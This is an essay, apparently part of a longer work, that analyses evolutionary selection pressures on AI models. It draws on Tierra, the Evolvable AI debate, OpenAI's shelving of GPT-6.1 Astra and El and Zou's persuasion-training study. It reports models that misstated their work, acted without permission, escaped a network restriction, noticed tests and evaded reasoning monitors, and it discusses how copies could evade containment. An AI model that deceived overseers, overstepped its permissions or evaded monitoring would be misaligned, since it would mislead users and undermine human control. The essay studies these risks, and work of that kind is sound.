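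Hendrycks would reply that competition dictates what developers choose. Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and an airline that neglects it can fail. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Some critics of nuclear power also predicted that competition between operators would erode safety standards, but the standards rose.

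Both examples involve failures that are hard to miss, such as a plane crash. But a customer whose AI agent misreports its own work may never find out.

Boudry and Friederich consider the related worry that developers can't see how their models work inside. They reply that early breeders knew nothing of genes and still got the animals they wanted. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene reactivated and made a variety of potato poisonous. This shows that people can select for traits whose causes they don't understand, but not that they can select for traits they can't observe. The potato's toxicity was observable, since a farmer who ate one would soon get sick.

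### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for more than a year most ChatGPT users talked to it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Users protested at once, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, which kept it available for about six more months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, adding that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

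There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. Training gave it a warm manner and a readiness to agree, which made people fond of it, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to paying customers. The case resembles Hendrycks's system that says "ouch", except that people liked talking to GPT-4o and didn't need to feel sorry for it.

It is less obvious which population selection was acting on. OpenAI ran many copies of GPT-4o at once, but they were identical, so selection could not favor one over another. The variation was among the few model versions OpenAI offered. Each version's fitness depended on how many conversations people started with it and on whether the company kept offering it. In a population that small, one reprieve is weak evidence of a trend. It could reflect a general advantage for warm models or just one company's embarrassment over a clumsy product launch.

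Some of GPT-4o's manner survived its withdrawal because developers deliberately put it into the next model. GPT-5 was not a copy of GPT-4o, and we can't point to any model descended from GPT-4o's weights on the menu after it left. But OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer within days of the protest, and later said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped the versions that followed. In the Price equation, this influence belongs to the copying part rather than the selection part, so a tally of surviving models would miss it.

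OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o in August because many customers objected, and in February it withdrew the model although the remaining enthusiasts objected again. OpenAI made both decisions, so people kept control of the model's reproduction throughout, as Boudry and Friederich would predict. The episode doesn't show what final goals the model had, if any, because a system that truly wanted to comfort people would have been kept for the same six months as one that produced agreeable sentences and wanted nothing.

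### GPT-6.1 Astra and its testers

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which would do longer and harder tasks with less supervision. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misstated what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall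 Street Journal did not name, and calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds.

This is nearly a pure case of what Boudry and Friederich describe. OpenAI's own staff kept the older Astra on sale and rejected a candidate version before the public had tried it, so users' attachment played no part. The staff selected against deception and overstepping limits, two of the traits that Hendrycks expects competition to reward.

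The unwanted traits grew from one version to the next while OpenAI was making the model better at something else, so they did not arise by selection among rivals either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent inside its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles. Customers want an agent to finish the job, but one that is very good at getting past obstacles may also get past a missing permission.

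Persistence and overstepping may not always come together. If they did, competition to finish more tasks would keep producing overstepping, and testers would have to remove it again from each new version, like the developers who must reset enough acquisitive copies every round. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model in the same series. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra is more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and to admit its limitations. It also scores 15 percentage points higher on a benchmark of professional tasks at medium effort. These measurements are OpenAI's own, and a smaller model may have fewer ways to overstep, but they suggest that capability and restraint can improve together.

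Shelving a model is also a weaker form of selection than putting down a dog, because OpenAI still had the weights and could build on them, while a dead dog can't breed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to look for the cause of the regression while it kept refining the underlying model, which might shape later versions of GPT-6. A version that never reaches customers can therefore still be the basis for later ones, which inherit its faults unless developers find them and train them out.

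OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the date on the model's safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary in that document, quoted in thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work.

In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 fell short on staying within its authority and on how it told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Seven weeks later it released a model that also reported its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra did. Without published scores for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can tell how much milder the fault had become. OpenAI's standard for release evidently allows a new model to be worse than the old one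 on some measures.

OpenAI also decides which versions are created. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the biggest on 28 August under new security requirements. It has less control over what a model does during training. According to Mint, a different internal model got around a network restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The model had not copied itself, so it still counted as domesticated rather than feral.

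Shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have done OpenAI little harm. The replacement arrived within weeks of the planned launch. Both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, had said publicly that it would make sense to slow down, and after a summer of security incidents a bad release might have hurt more than a late one. Hendrycks's claim is about developers who would lose their market if they held back. The GPT-6.1 case shows that a company will select against deception when a delay would do it little harm and a scandal would do it a lot. A developer in the opposite position might choose differently.

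### Selecting on what can be seen

Darwin wrote that man, as a breeder, "can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ. Boudry and Friederich quote the passage to introduce domestication. The same limit is the weak point in their case, because users and companies choose between AI models based on conversations, ratings and test scores. In situations these don't cover, users and companies can't tell a helpful model from one that only seems helpful.

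Before its withdrawal, GPT-4o had already given an example of selection for a visible trait, in this case users' liking for the model. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users so heavily that the company reversed it within days. By OpenAI's own account, the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went by the test and trial results and released the update.

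Selection on appearances can greatly change the mix of assistants on a market without anybody intending it. Suppose that 20% of assistants merely please their users and the rest are candid. In each round, users keep 90% of the pleasing assistants but only 80% of the candid ones, because candid assistants sometimes give them bad news. Developers then replace the discarded assistants with copies of the remaining ones. The ratio of pleasing to candid assistants grows by a factor of 9/8 each round, so the pleasing share rises from 20% to 22% after one round, about 45% after ten and more than 72% after twenty.

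If developers test every assistant before release and reject one pleasing assistant in nine but no candid ones, the test exactly cancels the users' preference, because 90% × 8/9 = 80%. If they reject one pleasing assistant in five, the pleasing share falls to about 8% after ten rounds. As in Lo and Zhao's model, a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart is enough to reverse the trend.

But the test has to keep working. Suppose half of the assistants it would have caught can tell they are being tested and behave candidly during the test. The rejection rate drops from one in five to one in ten, which is below the break-even point. The pleasing share then slowly starts to rise again, even though the developers still see the test catching offenders.

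OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi infers from the unchanged alignment scores that alignment has worsened, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. That is a guess, and OpenAI's earlier findings were milder. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which its staff had told the model to evade, and that the model was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

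In response to worries about deception, Boudry and Friederich argue that an agent that hides its selfishness to get through selection must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selfishness to grow by natural selection, it has to increase a little in each of many generations without designers ever responding effectively.

The point about circularity is sound, but it doesn't cover the pleasing assistant, which has no motive to hide. It spreads because users like it, and candour becomes rarer whether or not any system wants anything. The two OpenAI cases show that designers do respond to glaring changes. The company reversed the flattering update within days and stopped GPT-6.1 before release, but a rise from 20% to 22% is much easier to miss.

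How reliably buyers select for AI models that serve them well probably depends on the task. OpenAI's example of work for Terra is reading invoices and entering them into accounting software, and a customer can check those entries against the invoices. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a job or a marriage may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and will have decided long before then whether they like the assistant.

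## Programs that copy themselves: Tierra and the 2026 warning about evolvable AI

People decided to keep GPT-4o for a while and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but selection also works where nobody chooses. The biologist Thomas Ray (1991) could watch this happen in Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a simulated computer he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Its memory held short programs that copied themselves. Processor time served as their energy and memory as their living space, and Ray gave them no task to perform.

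He ran the programs on a simulated machine partly for safety. He warned that on a real machine, evolving code might become a virus that people would struggle to eradicate because its "genotypes" kept changing.

### How Tierra worked

Tierra's memory, the "soup", had room for 60,000 instructions. Each program occupied a block of memory and had its own simulated processor. A program could write only to its own block and to a second block that it reserved for its offspring. But it could read and run the code in any other program's block, and most of what happened later depended on this ability.

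The simulator gave each program a slice of processor time in turn, and Ray could set how the size of the slice varied with the program's length. If the slice grew in proportion to length, selection favoured neither long nor short programs. If every program got the same slice, selection favoured short ones, because they needed fewer instructions to make a copy.

Once the soup was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back. A program moved forward when one of its instructions failed, and it could move back by carrying out certain difficult instructions correctly. Faulty programs were therefore deleted early, and even sound ones became more likely to be deleted as they aged.

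Variation came from errors that Ray built in. The simulator flipped one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it ran, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. Almost any such change stops a program written in ordinary machine code from working, so Ray gave Tierra only 32 instructions. He also let programs find a place in the code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address, as one protein finds another by its shape.

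Each run began with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. It found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The first copy took 839 instructions and each later copy 813. After about 400,000 instructions the soup held some 375 of these programs, and the reaper began removing programs.

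### Parasites and what followed them

Flipping one bit in the ancestor program was enough to produce a parasite. The bit was the last one in instruction 42, which was part of the pattern marking the start of the copying routine. The flip turned that pattern into the one marking the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying routine.

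A 45-instruction program could not reproduce on its own. When it found no copying routine in its own block, its search continued into neighbouring blocks. If a full-length program lay within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the short program ran that program's routine to copy itself. This parasite did not harm its host directly, but it competed with the host for space and won where the rules favoured short programs. When hosts became scarce, parasites could not find a copying routine, made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations often do.

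Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites until a 51-instruction parasite appeared that overcame the resistance. In other runs Ray found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and reset the parasite's processor to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a soup of close relatives. Then 61-instruction programs spread that could reproduce only beside similar programs, with each passing control to its neighbour. Finally, "cheaters" as short as 27 instructions settled between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

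None of these programs could represent another program, let alone plan to exploit it. Persistence still spread because programs that made fewer errors lasted longer, and resource capture spread because a hyper-parasite took processor time from its victims. But nothing in Tierra behaved as if it were trying to control the soup. The successful programs mostly got ahead by being shorter or by using other programs' code and processor time.

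Whether programs grew depended on Ray's rule for sharing processor time. Under rules that favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When Ray favoured long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and levelled off, though in one run they passed 23,000. Under the neutral rule, program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another million or two. Using more memory hurt a program under one rule and helped it under another, so any general claim that selection rewards growth calls for caution.

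Parasitism also kept the population varied. With mutation switched off, Ray let host programs of 20 different lengths compete, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one added parasite, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite's own. These were differences in length, however, and Tierra's programs had no final goals for selection to narrow.

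### The warning of April 2026

*Evolvable AI*, a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, uses Tierra as a central example. It was written by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge.

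Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" setting, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In the ecosystem setting, they write, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports much of that list, though Ray had left every program's code open for others to run. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, adds the case of Avida, a later system that kept each program in protected memory and rewarded logic tasks. Hosts and parasites evolved against each other there too.

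Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve may matter more than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released large amounts of oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to earlier life without intending to.

They also doubt that AI developers will keep control of what they breed, as farmers have. Farmers select for milk yield or larger fruit, which doesn't help a cow or plant escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other species because they have more of it.

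The paper is more cautious about the present. According to The Brighter Side of News, it acknowledges that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves, that experiments in open-ended self-improvement still run in sealed-off test environments, and that breeding is less likely than an ecosystem to end in catastrophe.

### Boudry's objections

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but disputes how close uncontrolled evolution is. He later condensed the essay into a PNAS commentary, which Müller and colleagues answered in July.

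Part of the disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that evolves coding agents. It takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests that version, and may then use it as a parent for others. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that the tests are coding benchmarks that people chose, so people still decide which agents have descendants.

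Müller and colleagues also object that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and platforms may select for engagement while criminals select for skill at attacks. Boudry replies that domestication usually had no central control either. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan, and breeders produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things.

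He is right that different tastes favor different traits. But people who otherwise disagree may all prefer an agent that keeps going until the job is done, and a trait that everyone selects for will spread through all kinds of agents. Scattered control also makes correction harder, because a developer can reset only its own copies of an acquisitive agent.

On cognitive ability, Boudry cites chess programs, which have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its strength gives it no power over its operators. Greater ability could give that power to an agent with access to accounts and networks. OpenAI's difficulty in making GPT-6.1 Astra persistent without letting it overstep is closer to what worries Müller and colleagues.

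In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that people can test complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. Boudry accepts this and repeats his point that early breeders knew nothing about genes. But a rare fault matters more in a model with many copies than in a single dog. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 test runs would miss the fault about nine times in ten, and 100 million uses would then cause about a thousand failures.

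Boudry holds that a drive for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In Tierra, a full soup needed very roughly 300,000 instructions to replace itself, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million, or after something like ten generations. By the same estimate, the jump to much longer programs under the neutral rule took between about 600 and 5,000 generations. Programs quickly lost code they could borrow from others, but took much longer to build new machinery. That fits Boudry's estimate for complicated drives, but it also suggests that some unwelcome traits can evolve in very little time.

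The two sides also disagree about how to act while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that the principle has itself caused harm, for instance by slowing nuclear power and so prolonging pollution from fossil fuels. He is open to a narrower rule for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible. That rule would cover evolvable AI if Müller and colleagues' estimate of the danger is right.

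### Deception without a stake in survival

Müller and colleagues had cited deception in existing language models as a reason to distrust domestication. In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to their reply, Boudry denies that these models deceive in the relevant, biological sense, which is passing on false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing markings intends nothing, but it meets this definition because moths with better markings leave more offspring. A deployed language model gets no such benefit, since its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. It produces deceptive text, just as it can produce declarations of love, because it learned from people who wrote both.

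Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception matters less, because deception gives some leverage over people to a system that can act, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. The system might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Deception would then help create an ecosystem before selection within an ecosystem had favored deception.

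Müller and colleagues are right about harm, because someone who acts on a false report suffers the same loss whether or not the system gained from it. But Boudry's distinction matters for the selection argument, because deception will spread by selection only if successful deceivers leave more copies.

But Boudry goes too far in saying that nothing about a model's propagation depends on deceiving people. Users' affection kept GPT-4o on sale for six more months, and a model that hides its mistakes well may also please its users. If a company keeps that version and builds on it, concealment has helped the version spread. The benefit goes to the version rather than to the copy talking to a user, just as the moth's benefit goes to its genes. It is still uncertain whether this effect is stronger than developers' efforts to train deception away. Those efforts were stronger for GPT-6.1 Astra, where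 OpenAI had measured the problem.

Boudry also thinks the word "goal" is misleading. He writes that the goals of evolved creatures are fixed drives tied to a self that wants to survive, while those of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context. This is a fair challenge to the idea that AI systems will want power. It is a weaker objection to the claim that growth-promoting behaviour will become common, because Tierra's programs captured resources without having goals of either kind.

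### How well AI systems can copy themselves

To spread beyond its operators' control, a model would have to obtain computing resources, get its own weights out, install them elsewhere and keep the copies running. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these abilities separately with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. In its original study, AISI tested five leading models and found that they posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. They struggled with tasks such as passing service providers' identity checks for new customers.

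A model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed them all could. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of the abilities were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. More general skills had risen quickly, with models completing hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, against less than 5% in late 2023. The self-replication results date from the third quarter of 2025, so they probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

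In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite two more experiments. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, models exploited weaknesses in other machines to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues add that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". These results need not contradict their earlier statement about full self-replication, because a copy on another machine still needs somebody to provide electricity and repair the hardware.

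Copying alone isn't evolution, since selection requires differences between the copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) comes closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Leading AI models wrote the code for very small language models that copy themselves and pass on variations, which provided heredity and variation. The simplest self-copier was already too accurate for selection to show any improvement, so the researchers built a deliberately poor one to evolve in a population. Like Ray, they had to make mutations change a program gradually instead of breaking it, since ordinary program code is difficult to evolve.

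### When copies become a lineage

The biomedical researchers Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, ask how a regulator could tell that a system has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. They would have assessors look for five properties:

- the system can replicate or start new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions;
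- something creates variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging;
- rewards, market performance, survival or the evasion of controls select among the variants;
- the system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud services.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but it works in a sandbox on tests that people set. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 combined these features differently. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay said the intrusion collapsed the boundary between domesticated and feral, because the agents moved between public services and set up many short-lived workspaces to avoid detection.

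On that description, they had access to the outside world and could start new processes. For a lineage to form, an agent would also have to pass some change in its instructions, memory or code to later agents, and that change would have to make them last longer or multiply faster. The reader describes nothing of the kind. There is also no public sign that OpenAI's models, which broke out of their confines in another 2026 incident, left descendants with inherited traits.

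Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. This may be their most useful proposal, because the records would supply the figures that Price's formula requires. Their thresholds for release are less measurable than the title suggests. Most are prohibitions or pass-fail requirements, such as shutdown tests that developers set in advance and a ban on unsupervised self-deployment. A regulator could use them to check whether a developer had crossed a line, but not to measure how quickly a trait was spreading.

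The difference between copies and lineages would matter greatly if anyone had to eradicate a feral system. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect containment selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies are at large, defenders remove 99% of them in each sweep of the network, and the survivors multiply tenfold between sweeps. If all the copies are identical, the population falls to a tenth of its size each round and soon disappears.

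Now suppose ten of the original million have an inherited difference that lets half of them survive each sweep. The total still falls at first, to about 100,000 before the second sweep, 10,000 before the third and 2,250 before the fourth. By then more than half of the copies are resistant and the population begins to grow, so the defenders would lose after three seemingly successful rounds unless they found a better method.

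Boudry expects them to find a better method. He notes that computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions one awkward exception, which is that early humans drove many large animals to extinction because they were much more intelligent. He answers that feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones working for us, but this assumes that the domesticated systems are at least roughly as capable and remain loyal.

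Another reader supported Boudry by arguing that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so an escaped AI system might stay fairly docile. In Tierra, though, parasites lost the ancestor's copying routine within a few million instructions, because they did better without it. Docility would probably last in a feral population for as long as it did little to reduce survival or reproduction.

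### When variation is designed

Ray's programs varied because the simulator damaged them at random, whereas AI systems can vary on purpose. Müller and colleagues expect them to pass learned improvements directly to later versions, combine parts of different models, and borrow from public code, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from one another. Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate how much this changes the speed of evolution in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

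In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. One succeeds in one state of the environment and the other in the opposite state, and only those who chose correctly reproduce. As in *Alignment by Socialization*, lineages survive by hedging, and the one that grows fastest in the long run divides its members in proportion to the odds. If *p* is the probability of a state and *f* the share of the lineage that prepares for it, then the growth the lineage gives up each generation is

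**R = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f))**

This loss, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is zero when *f* equals *p*. If one of two states has an 80% chance and a lineage divides its members equally between them, the loss is about 0.19 in natural logarithms. The lineage's typical growth factor per generation is then about 18% lower than the best possible.

Under Darwinian evolution, every lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, so a population adapts only when a better lineage takes over. If the lineage with the 80–20 split starts as one in a thousand and all the others split equally, it typically needs about 36 generations to make up half the population, or about 72 if it starts as one in a million. Lo and Zhao prove that the takeover can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare enough.

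In Lamarckian evolution, individuals pass on what they learn, so adaptation no longer depends on a rare ideal variant. For example, if learning halved the distance to the best behaviour each generation, a lineage that began with the equal split would be within one percentage point of the best behaviour after five generations.

In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best and decide how many to try. When learning is effective enough, this is the fastest of the three mechanisms in the long run, and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows as roughly twice the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. On hard problems the gain approaches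 a ceiling.

Faster search doesn't help if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose a lineage already splits 70–30, which reduces its growth by about 2.5%, but its evaluator rewards an equal split. Each round of search improves its score and moves it further from the behaviour that works, until the loss of growth reaches 18%. Testing more variants only makes this happen sooner. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flattering was a small case of the same error.

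Designed variation also requires reasoning, which evolution in Tierra did not. An agent that writes its own successors has to judge which changes are improvements. If it protects its final goal, as Bostrom expected, it will change only the means. Selection would then have little variation in goals to act on, while abilities improved quickly. If the agent judges by a faulty measure, its successors may inherit that measure along with the improvements.

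In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can eventually correct a faulty evaluator, though perhaps slowly, because lineages that follow the evaluator grow less. But selection restores the behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest. That would be good for people while growth depends on customers who can tell whether a system serves them. In a feral population, selection would instead correct the system's mistakes about how to spread.

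## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Selection by customers benefits people only if customers can tell whether a system serves them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences that had no way to check the models' claims. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value to keep up.

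### How El and Zou trained and tested the models

The researchers gave three tasks to two fairly small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, the model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a pitch for it. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. The instructions always told the model to stay faithful to its source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

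Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each with a short biography. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two messages for each item, reasoning before each, and they kept the one that most of the 20 characters preferred. They then trained the model to make the winner more probable by minimising the average of −log π(*m* | *a*), where *a* is the item, *m* is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model assigns. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each character thought of both messages. These comments might show the model which parts of a pitch worked.

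Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new items. "Sales up 6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of these contests, where equally good models would each win half. It doesn't mean a shop sold 6.3% more.

To measure misconduct, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a fixed question about every message. For sales, it judged whether the pitch involved unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back". For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source, so a false promise without a number would not be flagged. One trained model's message counted as disinformation because it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 messages for each measure except encouragement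 of unsafe behaviour, where it agreed on 16.

### Where the headline figures come from

The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. El and Zou kept the same pairs when the paper went to the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The full results look less tidy:

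| Task and fault | Model | Training method | Gain over untrained model (points) | Messages with the fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, invented figures | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
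| | Llama | Text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, invented figures | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |

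Only the social media pair of figures comes from a single model, Qwen after text feedback. The sales gain of 6.3 comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, and that model's deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive pitches comes from Llama after text feedback. In the election pair, the gain comes from Llama after text feedback and the disinformation figure comes from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. This pairing understates the harm, because disinformation in Llama's own speeches rose by 26.2%.

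The percentages also make small changes look large. Llama's 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o graded the untrained Llama's pitches three times, the share it marked as deceptive ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase could easily be noise. Qwen's social media result is much larger, at about 32 more posts with invented figures in every 1,024.

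Misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception is Llama on social media, which invented fewer figures after training and still won more of its contests. In sales, Qwen gained almost nothing but misrepresented products more often, so an advantage in the market can't explain that increase. El and Zou report no control model trained on messages picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of any change came from selecting the winning messages and how much from further training on the model's own messages.

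El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The gains held up. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts in which GPT-4o found invented figures rose by 77.4%, compared with 188.6% in the first experiments. Much of that difference comes from the untrained model's rate, which was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second, even though its instructions never mentioned an audience. After text feedback the rate was 4.79% in both.

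Thirty-eight human participants chose between sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. El and Zou's significance test treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so their p-value overstates the certainty of the result. The choices still indicate that the improvement in persuasion carried over from simulated customers to people. They don't show that people fell for false claims, since GPT-4o had flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches.

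### Selection among messages

Training a language model to win customers, votes or attention meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The model's messages vary, the audience accepts some and rejects others, and the next version of the model writes messages more like the accepted ones. Deception became more common in most of the experiments, even though the instructions forbade it.

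However, keeping the better of two messages can at most double how common a feature is. If a feature appears in a share *p* of messages, at most 2*p* of the pairs contain it, so at most 2*p* of the winners do, even if it wins every time. Invented figures started at 1.66% of Qwen's posts, so they could appear in at most 3.3% of the winning posts. The trained versions reached 3.97% and 4.79%, both above that limit.

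The second set of experiments suggests that the starting rate may have been higher than 1.66%. But even from 2.70%, posts with invented figures would have had to beat posts without them about nine times in ten to reach 4.79% by selection alone. In the Price equation, any increase beyond the rate among the winning posts belongs to the copying part. Perhaps training taught Qwen a more vivid and specific style, which gave it more opportunities to get a number wrong. El and Zou didn't test this, but if it's true, a fault can spread because it accompanies something the audience likes.

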